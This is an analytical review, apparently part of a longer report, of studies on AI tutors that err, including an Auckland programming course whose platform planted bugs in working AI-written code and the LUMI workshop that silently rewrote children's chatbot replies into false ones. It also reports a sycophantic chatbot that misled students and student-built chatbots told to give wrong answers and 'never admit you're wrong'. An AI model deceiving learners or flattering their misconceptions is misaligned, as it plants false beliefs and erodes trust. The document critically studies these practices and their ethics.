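Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. The extra time seems a better explanation for their results than confusion, because the more confused pupils in the decimal trial learned less. Feedback with a mistake in it may also have contained enough correct material to be useful. The effect presumably depends on the kind of error, which the researchers list as a question for future work, along with long-term effects.

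The group with errors in half of its feedback is more relevant to a real tutor. Of the groups that received feedback, it was the only one that did not improve significantly. This could be chance, since each group had only about 63 learners. But a plausible explanation is that people who get only wrong feedback can learn to distrust all of it, while people who get a mixture have to judge each message separately. A tutor that planted errors would also give learners a mixture, mostly of true statements, so the success of the always-wrong group is weak support for planting errors.

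Learners who scored higher on the first test were better at recognizing wrong feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how much any kind of feedback helped them learn.

### How often learners notice

Neither trial measured how many individual false statements learners caught. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot for an introductory statistics course and programmed it to make particular factual errors, in order to measure detection rather than to teach.

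The conditions favored detection. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and could search the web. The researchers told them to report problems using a button on each chatbot reply and paid a small bonus for doing so. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the university where Li works.

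That suggests learners missed up to 85% of the errors. The true rate may be a little lower, because some people probably noticed a problem but didn't press the button. They missed errors even though they knew the chatbot might be wrong and had a reason to look for mistakes, which is more than a notice under a chat window usually provides.

Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for participants whose chatbot made none. The gap partly reflects people using a wrong answer on the problem they were working on, so it doesn't measure how many false ideas about statistics they would still believe a month later. Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed both learning and learners' confidence in their own ability. The design was quasi-experimental, which makes the estimates less secure than those from a fully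 randomized trial, but a gap of 30 points or more is hard to dismiss.

Novices did worse, and the interviews help explain why. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already thought. This works for someone who knows the subject, but it misses errors that match a pupil's own misconception. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on new topics. Stevens reports that errors reduced accuracy more among participants with less prior knowledge and among women. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors. Li advises keeping such chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time, and perhaps introducing them later, when students know the basics and are revising for a test.

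Accidental errors can also do more harm than random ones to a learner with a misconception, because language models tend to agree with their users. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one of which was more inclined to agree with them. The students corrected their misconceptions less when they used the more agreeable chatbot, and they more often followed wrong or irrelevant advice. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

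People do far better when finding the error is the whole task. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions written by GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, and asked whether each was correct. Two were wrong, and the students accepted a wrong solution only 7.9% of the time. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students don't reliably detect such errors, but this seems too harsh given a success rate of 92%.

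These students had all taken or were taking a relevant course, and each judged only two wrong solutions, so the difference in task doesn't fully explain the contrast with the statistics learners. But the contrast is very large, and it suggests that learners will catch many more planted errors when the tutor asks them to judge a particular piece of work than when they come across the errors while trying to learn something else.

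The same students also rejected correct solutions 21.1% of the time, and nearly a third of the time for one of the two correct solutions. A tutor that makes learners suspicious will lead some of them to reject true statements. Anyone measuring missed errors should therefore also count false alarms, because otherwise a learner who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Knowledge of the subject helps, but an AI's errors can still mislead experts. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarizes medical research, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one of the two groups, the researchers had inserted serious errors into those suggestions. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though its members knew medicine and had received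 far more instruction about AI than a disclaimer gives a pupil.

### What a warning changes

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, of Saarland University in Germany, isolated the effect of a warning by varying only the warning and keeping everything else the same. Their study, *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, involved 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo in fall 2025. The tutor taught simultaneous equations, with hints and feedback from a cartoon fox called Maddox.

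One group saw a pop-up that began "Maddox can make mistakes" and urged them to read his messages thoughtfully and think critically about his guidance. The other group's pop-up said "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Each message appeared three times, once for each new method of solving the equations. Since both groups were asked to read carefully, any difference between them should come from the mention of mistakes.

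Maddox made no errors. The researchers had written all his hints in advance, without a language model, and both groups used the same tutor. The pupils who saw the warning still asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made or how long they spent on each step.

Asking Maddox for another hint is an odd response to a warning that he may be wrong, because the hint isn't an independent check on him. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted him to clarify hints they doubted, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. They also acknowledge that asking for many hints can be a way to avoid thinking. Test scores might have helped to separate these explanations, but many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, and the researchers don't report the scores.

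The result is also statistically fragile. The researchers compared the groups on three measures and found a difference on one, with p = 0.02. A standard correction for three comparisons would require p below about 0.017. So the warning probably changed what pupils did, but a repeat of the study could easily find no difference.

The warning was a little misleading, since it told pupils to expect mistakes from a character whose hints contained none. It was much milder than Dr. K's false announcement that a lecture contained a lie, and the researchers held a short debriefing afterward. But a designer should be wary of using a false warning as a study aid, because pupils who look for mistakes and never find any may reasonably conclude that such warnings mean nothing.

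A warning had no detectable effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each designed to fit two diagnoses equally well. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half of the students also saw ChatGPT's standard warning, displayed prominently. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

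The title of that paper is stronger than its evidence. The students took ChatGPT's advice only about half as often as people in earlier research had taken advice from others, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from halving the odds that students changed a diagnosis to more than doubling them. And because the cases were ambiguous, students who followed the advice weren't making a mistake. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a warning would help a trusting beginner catch a plain falsehood.

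A stronger signal does reduce reliance. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty doesn't help learners tell which replies to doubt, and the researchers note that learners who stop using the chatbot still need something to keep them engaged with the material. Shorter replies made learners better at detecting faulty logic, presumably because they had less text to check, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

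In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between being skeptical of a reply, checking it, and relying on it, which helps interpret these results. A general warning can at most make the learner more skeptical. She still has to decide which of fifty statements to check, find a way to check it, and understand what she finds. The statistics learners could check statements with a textbook and a search engine, but they mostly lacked a reason to doubt one particular sentence.

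In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Cues about where to look worked better. Citing sources made checking easier and reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one set of experiments across three kinds of task, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Most of the research concerned medicine, shopping and office work, so these findings may not fully apply to classrooms.

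For a mathematics tutor, a targeted warning might be "I sometimes misread diagrams, so compare my description with the picture." The pupil then knows what to check and how. This warning would have suited GPT-4o in the physics trial, where it correctly answered 68% of the questions without images but only 27% of those with several images.

The general warning is still useful. It is true of any tutor that uses a language model, it is easy to display, and a learner who later finds a mistake can't complain that the company had promised perfection. But learners must still find nearly all the errors themselves, and those who know least are the worst at finding them. Designers therefore can't rely on the warning to protect beginners from false statements, whether accidental or planted. That protection has to come from a correction that reaches every learner, including those who noticed nothing.

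Better models will make this harder in one respect. With a tutor as accurate as LearnLM was in the UK trial, a pupil could see the warning every day for months without catching a mistake, and she would have little reason to be alert when one came. Nagashima and colleagues propose testing warnings in tutors that do make errors, and a programming course has tried something similar by combining a general warning with bugs its designers had planted.

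## The programming course that planted bugs in AI-written code

The course introduced first-year students at the University of Auckland to the programming language C. Students described short programs in plain English, and an AI assistant wrote them. Whenever the assistant wrote a program that worked, the software tried to put a bug in it before the student saw it. Of the 1,037 students enrolled, 917 took part.

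The researchers wanted students to practice checking AI-written code, as professional programmers have to. But a good assistant nearly always gives students working programs, so they have little reason to read the code.

### The course a year earlier

*Prompt Programming* (Pădurean, Denny and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same team had already run the platform in the course without planted bugs. A student sees some example inputs and the output the program should give for each, such as a row of numbers and how many of them are negative. She describes the program to the assistant, reads the code that comes back, and can press a button to run it against tests she can't see. If it fails, she can send another message. In each lab, at least 96% of participants solved enough tasks to pass.

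The students ran roughly two-thirds of the programs they received. They were much more likely to run a correct program than a faulty one, so many of them were apparently judging the code before running it.

When a program failed, however, few students seem to have gone back to the code. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming*, sorted 174 students' accounts of what they did next. Most often, students clarified their request or looked at the examples again. Fewer traced the code or studied the failed tests, and some simply pasted the test results into their next message. The platform didn't let students edit the code, which frustrated some. The researchers suggested that "a more radical approach" would be to plant bugs that students had to find and fix by hand.

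Many of the assistant's accidental bugs that year came from gaps in students' requests, because it received only the student's description of the task. One student asked for a function that added up the even numbers in a list. The assistant's function did this but failed the tests, because the student hadn't mentioned that it had to be called "foo". In the trial with undergraduates, by contrast, the AI had the right answer but explained it with false physics.

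### How the platform broke working code

The next version of the platform let students edit the code. It ran each new program against the hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged, with its accidental bug. If it passed, the platform sent it back to the model with an instruction to insert a bug. The altered program replaced the working one in the assistant's reply only if it compiled, so that the student could run it, and failed the tests, so that there was something to fix.

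One task was to count the negative numbers in a list. A working program goes through the list and adds one to a counter each time it finds a negative number. One of the planted bugs changed a single line:

```
count++;        original: add one
count += 2;     planted:  add two
```

Given the list −3, 5, −1, the altered program returns 4 instead of 2. Another planted bug in the same task removes the step that sets the counter to zero, so the program starts counting from whatever number is already in memory. The logs contain 440 distinct planted bugs across five tasks, and most are small mistakes that a human programmer could plausibly make.

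Some working programs reached students unchanged, presumably because the model had failed to produce a usable bug. About 44% of the replies that students responded to contained a planted bug and about 7% contained correct code, so the platform broke roughly 86% of the programs that had originally worked.

### What students did about the bugs

The researchers analyzed 2,636 sessions, each consisting of one student's attempt at one task. For the main comparison, they used only sessions in which the assistant's first reply contained a bug, and looked at what the student did next.

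| | First bug was planted | First bug was accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Student sent a new message instead | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Success rate when editing | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Success rate when sending a new message | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Immediate success overall | 89.9% | 51.2% |

Students who encountered a planted bug were more likely to open the code and much more likely to succeed immediately. But when a student sent a new message, the researchers counted that message as successful if the assistant's next program would have passed the tests before the platform put a bug in it. In most of those cases, the student never saw the working program.

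Multiplying each success rate by how often students chose that action separates real repairs from these hypothetical ones:

planted: 0.676 × 0.922 + 0.315 × 0.877 ≈ 0.62 + 0.28 = 0.90

accidental: 0.454 × 0.633 + 0.517 × 0.433 ≈ 0.29 + 0.22 = 0.51

So students repaired the first planted bug themselves in about 62% of cases, compared with 29% for the first accidental bug. In another 28% of the planted cases, they wrote a message good enough to get a working program but usually received another broken one. The researchers' definition reasonably measures how good the message was, but 89.9% overstates how often students had a working program.

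Planted bugs also needed smaller repairs. The median edit after a planted bug changed four characters, the number needed to turn `count += 2` back into `count++`. After an accidental bug, the median was 24. Students needed an average of 1.5 rounds of editing and running the code after planted bugs, and 2.2 after accidental ones.

Students who sent a message instead tended to write different things after accidental bugs than after planted ones. The researchers classified 204 messages by hand. After a first accidental bug, the most common kind of message corrected the function's name, inputs or type of output, and the next most common added missing details about the task. Across whole sessions, messages about planted bugs most often gave the assistant guidance on fixing the code.

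### Why the comparison isn't causal

The researchers don't conclude that planting a bug makes students edit more or succeed more often. The platform planted bugs only in programs that already passed the tests, so the student's request had always been good enough and the program was always a small fix away from working. When a bug was accidental, the request might have left something out. Asking again was then sensible, and fixing the code by hand could mean rewriting much of it.

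The students probably differed too. Those whose first request produced a working program had described the task well, and they may have been better at C in general.

The overall percentages also partly compare easy tasks with hard ones. About 81% of the first planted bugs came from the two easiest tasks, counting negatives and finding the last zero in a list, compared with 53% of the first accidental bugs. On the hardest task, adding binary numbers, 93% of first replies contained an accidental bug, and only about half of the students who tried the task ever solved it.

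Comparing bugs within the same task removes that last problem. Immediate success was still clearly higher after planted bugs in all four tasks with enough data. The greater tendency to edit was clear only in the two easy tasks. In the other two, sorting part of a list and filling in a grid of numbers, the difference was small enough to be chance.

The platform got students to read and repair code, as intended. As would be expected, they handled small planted errors in nearly finished programs better than larger, unintended errors in programs based on a misunderstanding of the task. Because the errors differed in size and kind, this doesn't show that students handle deliberate errors better than unintended ones.

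### Whether they learned to check code

The study had no control group and no test of learning, so nobody knows whether students became better at checking AI-written code. The previous year's class can't serve as a control, because those students couldn't edit the code and had to solve different tasks for credit. Despite the planted bugs, 897 of the 917 students who took part solved the two tasks they needed.

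*AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool*, by Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov, compared two years of students at a C++ club in Kazakhstan. Students who corrected deliberate errors in ChatGPT's code scored higher in exams than the previous year's members, who had improved or extended working code. But the exam tasks also differed between the two years, so the scores are weak evidence of which method taught more.

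The Auckland students thought the exercise had helped them. They often mentioned understanding code and debugging, and one compared tracing a program in your head to solving chess puzzles. Another valued practicing on bugs they would never have made themselves. Metcalfe's review treated this as a risk of showing people other people's errors, but the risk is probably smaller for a student who has just watched the program fail.

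These comments deserve somewhat less weight because students were asked what benefits the deliberate mistakes had for their learning, but were not asked about drawbacks. On the rating questions, about 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-written code, which is at least a reason to practice reading AI-written code.

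The platform was built around GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced as the company's most cost-efficient small model. A current model would make fewer mistakes and interpret vague requests better, so planted bugs would make up a larger share of the errors students saw. Some accidental failures would remain, such as when a function had to be called "foo" but nobody had told the model.

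### What students knew about the bugs

The researchers warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the interface didn't show which bugs were planted. The errors were in the assistant's own replies to sincere requests, so in the terms used for the decimal question, they were own-voice errors with a warning.

The warning was true and stronger than the usual small print, but it still pointed students toward the wrong explanation. A student who met a planted bug would naturally think the assistant had failed to write her program correctly, when it had written a working program and the platform had then had bugs added. Postman's speech therefore both announced the deliberate errors and warned of honest ones.

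Few students can have come away believing that a broken program worked, because they had to pass the tests to get credit. Like the feedback in the decimal tutors, the tests were reliable and separate from the source of the mistakes. The learners with the statistics chatbot had no such check and missed most of its errors.

This protection also weakened the exercise. Students practiced locating and repairing bugs, but they could rely on the tests to show that a bug existed. Someone who reads a program only after it fails gets no practice in doubting code that looks fine, and will need that habit when working on a program without good tests.

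Planted bugs could also mislead students about how well they had written their requests. The course was partly meant to teach them to describe programs clearly. Without planted bugs, a failed test is a fair sign that the description left something out, but with them a student can write a perfect description and see the same failure. After a first planted bug, students' messages were about as likely to add to or repeat the task description as to give the assistant guidance about the fix. Some of these students presumably thought their request was to blame. The researchers didn't measure this, but it is the false belief the design was most likely to produce, and passing the tests later would not have corrected it.

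Suppose a student reports that the count comes out double and asks the assistant for a corrected program. The assistant fixes it, the program passes the tests, and the platform usually inserts another bug. On the task of finding the last zero, only about 3% of working programs reached students without an added bug, so a student who never edited the code could have kept asking for a long time.

Students were meant to get past the bugs by editing the code by hand, which the researchers wanted them to practice, but the beginners who knew the least C were the least able to do so. This seems harder to defend than the first planted bug, because a student who asks for a correction has made it plain that she wants a correct answer. Dr. K's finance students could wait until Monday for one, but the platform gave this student no way to leave the exercise and get it.

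### Telling students more

*BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024), an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, gave 741 Auckland students programs with bugs added by a language model or an instructor, and told them the bugs were deliberate. Each student had to find an input that exposed the bug, then enter both the program's wrong output and the correct one. For example, a program meant to add up the positive numbers in a list used `<` instead of `>`, so for 1, −2, 3 it returned −2 instead of 4.

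To answer, a student has to understand both what the program should do and what it actually does, which is hard to achieve by trial and error. Nobody misleads her, but she doesn't practice deciding whether a failure comes from the code or from her own request, because she didn't write one. Students did have to make that decision when the assistant's replies contained planted bugs, and marking each bug would have given the answer away.

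The researchers could have announced the bugs in general terms without spoiling the exercise. They could have told students, "When the assistant writes a working program, we usually put a bug in it for you to fix." Students would still have had to work out which kind of failure they were looking at. The tests already revealed that the code was wrong, so it is hard to see what the exercise gained by not telling them. Students who knew about the planted bugs might have started editing at once without checking their requests, which is a reasonable worry that an experiment could settle.

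The last question on the closing questionnaire described the model as one that "deliberately makes mistakes", so any student who hadn't realized this could learn it there. One student replied, "Really... it's a model designed to intentionally make mistakes," and added, "I had my suspicions." The researchers say this student was reminded that the bugs were deliberate, but the comment reads more as if the student had just found out.

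The student then theorized that language models pick up bad habits from one another, including giving deliberately wrong answers so that the user has to send another message, which means "more user engagement". The student concluded that it was good to learn how to work around the problem because it was so common.

The student was wrong about the researchers' motive, which was to make students read the code, but fairly described what happened in the course, where a student who asked again usually did get another wrong program. We can't tell from one comment how many others felt the same, especially since it answered a question about benefits. But this student knew the errors were deliberate, didn't know why, and came up with an explanation that made AI companies in general look dishonest. A sentence or two at the start explaining the purpose might have prevented that.

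The researchers list the lack of disclosure among the study's limitations and call for research on how different levels of transparency affect students' trust and engagement. They also propose trials that plant bugs for some students and not others, or vary how often bugs are planted, and then test what students learned. Such trials should include a group that knows about the planting from the start, because existing designs have often told learners less, as with the hidden errors in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*.

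## The chatbot workshop that hid planted errors from children

The children in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* had nothing as reliable as the tests that showed the Auckland students when a program was broken. In three workshops, 115 learners used a website called LUMI to build their own chatbots, and LUMI sometimes replaced a chatbot's reply with a false one without telling them.

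The largest group of learners was 76 second- and third-graders, aged 7 to 9, at a summer program in five elementary schools. Another 24 learners, aged 10 to 13, attended a two-day camp at a university, and 15 teenagers joined weekly sessions online.

### How a vague instruction led to a false answer

A child set up a chatbot by describing its purpose, personality, tone and rules, then chatted with it to see how it behaved. A separate language model graded her settings on how clear they were, how specific the rules were and how well the parts fitted together. If any grade was low, LUMI rewrote the chatbot's reply to be materially wrong but still fluent and in character. The false replies stopped once she had improved the settings enough that no grade was low.

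*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the youngest group. Each child turned a favorite toy into a chatbot and asked it about *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, a picture book they had read in class. The grading guide gives the purpose "To answer questions" and the rule "Be family friendly" as examples that deserve a low grade. The rewriting changed details such as numbers, times, places and names. In the researchers' example, "The caterpillar ate three apples" becomes "The caterpillar ate five apples."

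In the book, the caterpillar eats one apple, so the supposedly correct sentence is wrong too. This is probably just a careless example, but it illustrates a real problem with the toys. They ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that makes plenty of mistakes of its own, so a child who noticed an error couldn't tell whether the model had made it or the software had planted it.

### Why the researchers did it, and who agreed

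The researchers wanted to study how students notice and respond to unreliable answers. They also argued that students have to see an AI make mistakes to learn about them. They cited Li and colleagues' study of uncertain and shorter chatbot replies, which supports this claim indirectly at best.

Xiao and colleagues add the practical reason that teachers could create errors for a lesson instead of waiting for them to occur. This makes more sense for the older students, because they could choose models as strong as GPT-5.4 and might have gone a whole session without seeing a mistake.

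Parents or guardians gave written consent, and the students gave *assent*, a child's own agreement to take part. A university ethics board approved the procedures. Neither paper reports whether the consent forms mentioned planted errors.

All students did the same activities, whether or not they had consent to take part in the research. One family in the youngest group declined, and their child presumably saw the planted errors like everyone else. The consent forms therefore determined only whose data the researchers could use.

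LUMI's interface gave no sign that the feature was on, and students couldn't turn it off. The students did have lessons on AI "hallucinations," false statements that a language model makes up. For the youngest group, the feature came on just before a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives," in which children checked their toys' answers against the book. The lessons warned children about AI mistakes in general, but neither paper mentions telling them that adults had arranged some of the mistakes.

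The papers also don't report whether anyone told the children afterward. Researchers often leave such details out, so this doesn't show that nobody did.

### What the children noticed

The researchers built the feature partly to study whether children notice errors, but neither paper reports how many planted errors the children caught or missed. The closest evidence comes from the youngest group's chat logs, in which Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, where a toy did something that clashed with what the child evidently expected. Most were about the toy's identity or memory, such as when a toy got its own name wrong.

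Only seven episodes concerned facts. The child corrected the toy in all seven, and in six also kept pressing and tested it again. When one toy denied that the caterpillar had eaten on Thursday, the child wrote "you're lying" and demanded the truth. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether that error was planted.

These numbers can't show what share of the errors children missed, because a child who believed a false answer would usually leave no sign of it in the log. Adults using the statistics chatbot missed most of its errors, so it would be surprising if seven-year-olds caught nearly all of theirs.

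The children also planted errors. At least 19 of the 68 who chatted with their toys told them something false, apparently to see whether the toys would accept it. One asked where the caterpillar had found the two pears he ate on Wednesday. The toy replied that he had eaten them on Tuesday, and the child later asked again. Some of these statements may have been mistakes, but many of the children evidently understood that saying something wrong could be a test. They could probably have understood if told that their toys would do the same.

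### What they might wrongly have concluded

A child who believes that the caterpillar ate five apples will not be harmed by the mistake, and she could check the book. The older students built chatbots such as mathematics tutors, and a few built ones about health and wellness, where a fluent error matters more. Their version of LUMI had a Fact Check button that used another model to check the answer. The researchers don't report how often it caught a planted error.

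A false belief about *why* the chatbot was wrong would probably do more lasting damage. Suppose a child gives her toy the purpose "To answer questions," and it gets the story wrong. When she describes the purpose in more detail, the mistakes stop. She will conclude that her vague instruction caused them, which is true in LUMI. But an ordinary chatbot doesn't get the number of apples wrong because its purpose was described too vaguely.

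Clear instructions help, particularly an instruction to rely on a given text, but a model with excellent instructions still makes mistakes. A child who has learned that good settings prevent mistakes has less reason to check for them. She may also come to blame herself when an AI misleads her.

The Auckland platform could mislead students in the opposite way, by making a good request look faulty. LUMI planted errors only when the settings were poor, so the child's explanation fitted everything she saw in LUMI. It would mislead her only when she used other chatbots.

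One middle-school student's account fits this worry. The student's chatbot had been "hallucinating a lot," so the student added a rule telling it to always double-check information. The student said this "helped a lot," and the chatbot's displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. The researchers present this as an example of students using rules to make a chatbot more reliable. They don't discuss whether the new rule had simply raised the student's grade and stopped the planted errors. The grading guide for the youngest group lists a similar rule, "Crosscheck information provide sources," as an example of a high-scoring one.

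Perhaps those errors were the model's own and the rule really did help. The student had no way to find out.

The surveys had the same problem. Middle-school students' confidence that they could build a trustworthy chatbot rose more than anything else the researchers measured (*d* = 1.90). One question was whether they could design prompts that minimize false responses. Their confidence may have been partly justified, since the lessons taught some sound methods, but they had also practiced on software that stopped inserting false answers when their settings improved. The closing questionnaire asked whether the tool had helped students see "how and why chatbots sometimes give wrong answers," and a student who had learned the wrong reason could sincerely have agreed.

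Fewer of the youngest children may have drawn this conclusion. A child responded by changing the toy's settings in only three of the 58 episodes. Most children corrected the toy in conversation, which would not have stopped the planted errors. But a class activity on writing a better prompt encouraged them to revise their settings and test again, so some may have seen the errors stop then.

Planted errors could also damage a classmate's reputation. The older students tested one another's chatbots, wrote down any hallucinations they saw and rated how trustworthy each chatbot was. A student could mark down a classmate's work because of an error that the researchers' software had inserted. Students also compared language models, and some judged certain models more trustworthy than others. If the replies they compared included planted errors, those judgments were based partly on errors that came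 from LUMI, not from the models.

Xiao and colleagues caution their readers not to mistake the planted errors for spontaneous failures of the model. The children needed the same caution.

### Chatbots that were wrong on purpose

Like the researchers, some of the middle-school students designed chatbots to give wrong answers on purpose. Of the 34 hobby chatbots the students built, five were meant to give wrong answers and another five to talk nonsense or wander off topic. One student instructed a chatbot to give incorrect answers for entertainment and "never admit you're wrong." Another turned up the confidence setting on a similar chatbot so that it would sound sure of itself even when it was wrong.

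A third student had built one chatbot about science and another that gave false answers, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. The researchers conclude that some younger students judge a chatbot by whether it fulfills its purpose, even when that purpose is to mislead. But they quote only one student who said this about a chatbot designed to be wrong.

The high-school students valued openness more than the middle-school students did, and said trust depended on whether a chatbot admits its limits. On a scale from 1 to 3, they set their chatbots' transparency higher on average (2.59, compared with 2.28 for middle-school students) and confidence lower (2.29, compared with 2.62). One of them found that a chatbot with high confidence and assertiveness was "stubborn" when corrected, while one with medium settings accepted the correction.

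Age may not explain the difference. The two groups attended different programs, and the middle-school students had to build a hobby chatbot as well as an academic one, which gave them more opportunity for jokes. At least one high-school student also linked trust to how well a chatbot served its purpose.

Even the younger student's standard doesn't clearly excuse LUMI. That student had built the chatbot and knew it was supposed to be wrong. As far as the papers report, nobody had told the children using LUMI that it was meant to produce errors, so they couldn't judge whether it was working as intended. By the older students' standard, LUMI would have to admit its errors and correct them.

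### How children treat a source that has been wrong

*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* is better support for showing children mistakes than the study the researchers cite. It suggests that seeing some nonsense may make children more alert to subtler misinformation later. According to a researcher's account in Scientific American, children who had noticed errors on a platform checked its new claims more, while those who had seen none hardly checked at all.

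The word "detectable" in that title matters because noticing the errors made these children more careful. LUMI's rewriting was supposed to produce plausible errors, which children could miss, and a child who misses an error has no new reason to be careful. The evidence therefore favors errors that children can catch or that somebody soon points out.

Children who notice errors may still trust the source. *Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents judge online sources, discusses an earlier experiment by Einav and colleagues in which children could identify most of the errors on a webpage when prompted, but didn't seem to treat them as a reason to reject the page. A lesson that only asks children to find mistakes may therefore leave out the next step of deciding what those mistakes imply about the source's other claims.

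A child's agreement does not always show what she believes. In *The Quest for Truth*, many children endorsed an adult's surprising claim even after they had tested it themselves and knew it was wrong. The share was 43% with one group of experimenters and 29% with another. They may have been reluctant to contradict an adult. So a child who types "ok" after a false answer has not necessarily been fooled, and designers who want to know what she believes should watch whether she checks the answer.

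Younger children also find it harder to correct false beliefs later. In *Children’s ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, children read two websites and later had to recall which site each piece of information came from. Just before the test, some heard that one site was not credible and that they should ignore its information. Only the 10- to 12-year-olds who heard this did better than chance at reporting information from the credible site. Most of the children in the LUMI workshops were younger than that. Telling a seven-year-old at the end of the week that some of her toy's answers were false would require her to remember which facts came from the toy and which from the book. It would be much better to show her each false sentence and the right answer soon after she reads it.

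### What research ethics requires

Psychologists sometimes have to mislead people to study them. For example, a study of whether people notice errors may not work if participants know in advance that the errors are there. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, allows psychologists to mislead participants under certain conditions. The LUMI researchers mostly work in computing and education, so the code may not bind them, but it is a useful test.

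| What the code requires | What the two papers report |
|---|---|
| The study's likely value justifies the deception | Children needed to see AI mistakes, and researchers wanted to study their reactions |
| No effective honest method is feasible | No discussion of announcing the errors |
| Researchers don't expect the study to cause pain or severe distress | Nothing to suggest either |
| Researchers explain the deception by the end of data collection at the latest | Nothing either way |
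| Participants can then withdraw their data | Nothing either way |

The researchers hoped the children would catch LUMI's errors, which is a fair defense against the charge that the false facts were deceptive. It is a less convincing defense of not telling the children that the errors were planted. The feature was supposed to teach them about AI mistakes, so they would naturally take the planted errors for the AI's own.

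The feature has the most difficulty meeting the requirement that no honest method would work. Teachers could have said, "Sometimes we make your toy get the story wrong. See if you can catch it," and the children would still have had to find the errors. The Spanish third-graders seemed to cope well with a similar announcement. Concealment is easier to justify as a way to study what children notice without a warning. But these children were already having lessons about AI mistakes, and neither paper reports how many planted errors they noticed.

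US regulations take a similar approach. A study that leaves out something important when seeking consent generally needs an ethics board to waive or alter the usual consent requirements. One condition is that participants receive additional information afterward where appropriate. Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) explains that this condition is intended to require debriefing in deception research. The papers don't report whether LUMI's ethics board granted such a waiver.

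*Debriefing* means telling participants what a study was really about and trying to correct any false beliefs it gave them. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes the American Psychological Association's 1982 rules, which gave researchers who had good reason to delay or withhold this information a special duty to make sure that participants came to no harm. The Society for Research in Child Development's older principles, in SRCD (2007), required researchers to satisfy their colleagues that a deception was essential. If researchers had reason to think the deception would affect children badly, they also had to take steps afterward to help the children understand. The society has since issued *Ethical Principles and Standards for Developmental Scientists* (2021).

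US rules let researchers ask adults to agree in advance to be unaware of a study's nature or purpose, or misled about it. With that agreement, certain low-risk experiments that involve deception can skip full ethics review, according to the text published by the Social Security Administration. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, reasons in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that the risk is low and that the advance agreement respects people's right to decide for themselves.

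A study that includes children doesn't qualify for this route. The first question in Wayne State University's *Guidance on Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2018) is whether all participants are adults. That seems sensible. A seven-year-old can agree to play a game in which her toy sometimes gets things wrong, but she may not understand what it means to let researchers mislead her for reasons they won't explain until later. Her parents can agree on her behalf, but she may still believe the false answer.

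### The same lesson without a study

All these protections apply only if the lesson is research, which US regulations define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A teacher who used LUMI with the same planted errors only to teach would not need approval from a research ethics board, just as Dr. K did not need it to lie to his finance class. The rules on consent and debriefing would not apply either.

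There are good reasons for this. Teachers make hundreds of small decisions a day about what to tell children and when, and a board couldn't review them all. Schools and parents provide some oversight, and a teacher aims to benefit her own pupils, whereas a researcher also wants data. But a false belief that a child picks up in class is just as false as one picked up in a study.

The workshops already included a case close to this one. The code has a separate rule, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, on protecting students from bad consequences for declining to take part in research. The LUMI researchers seem to have followed its spirit, since the child whose family declined could still join the lessons. But the papers describe no version of the lessons without planted errors. For that child, LUMI was ordinary teaching, and declining the research did not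 mean declining the false answers.

A commercial AI tutor could use the same feature with far more children, and these rules would not require its maker to tell them afterward unless it was also running a study that the rules covered. A classroom teacher who forgets to correct an error can do it the next day, but a child may close an app after one false answer and never open it again.

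## Whether consent makes a planted error honest

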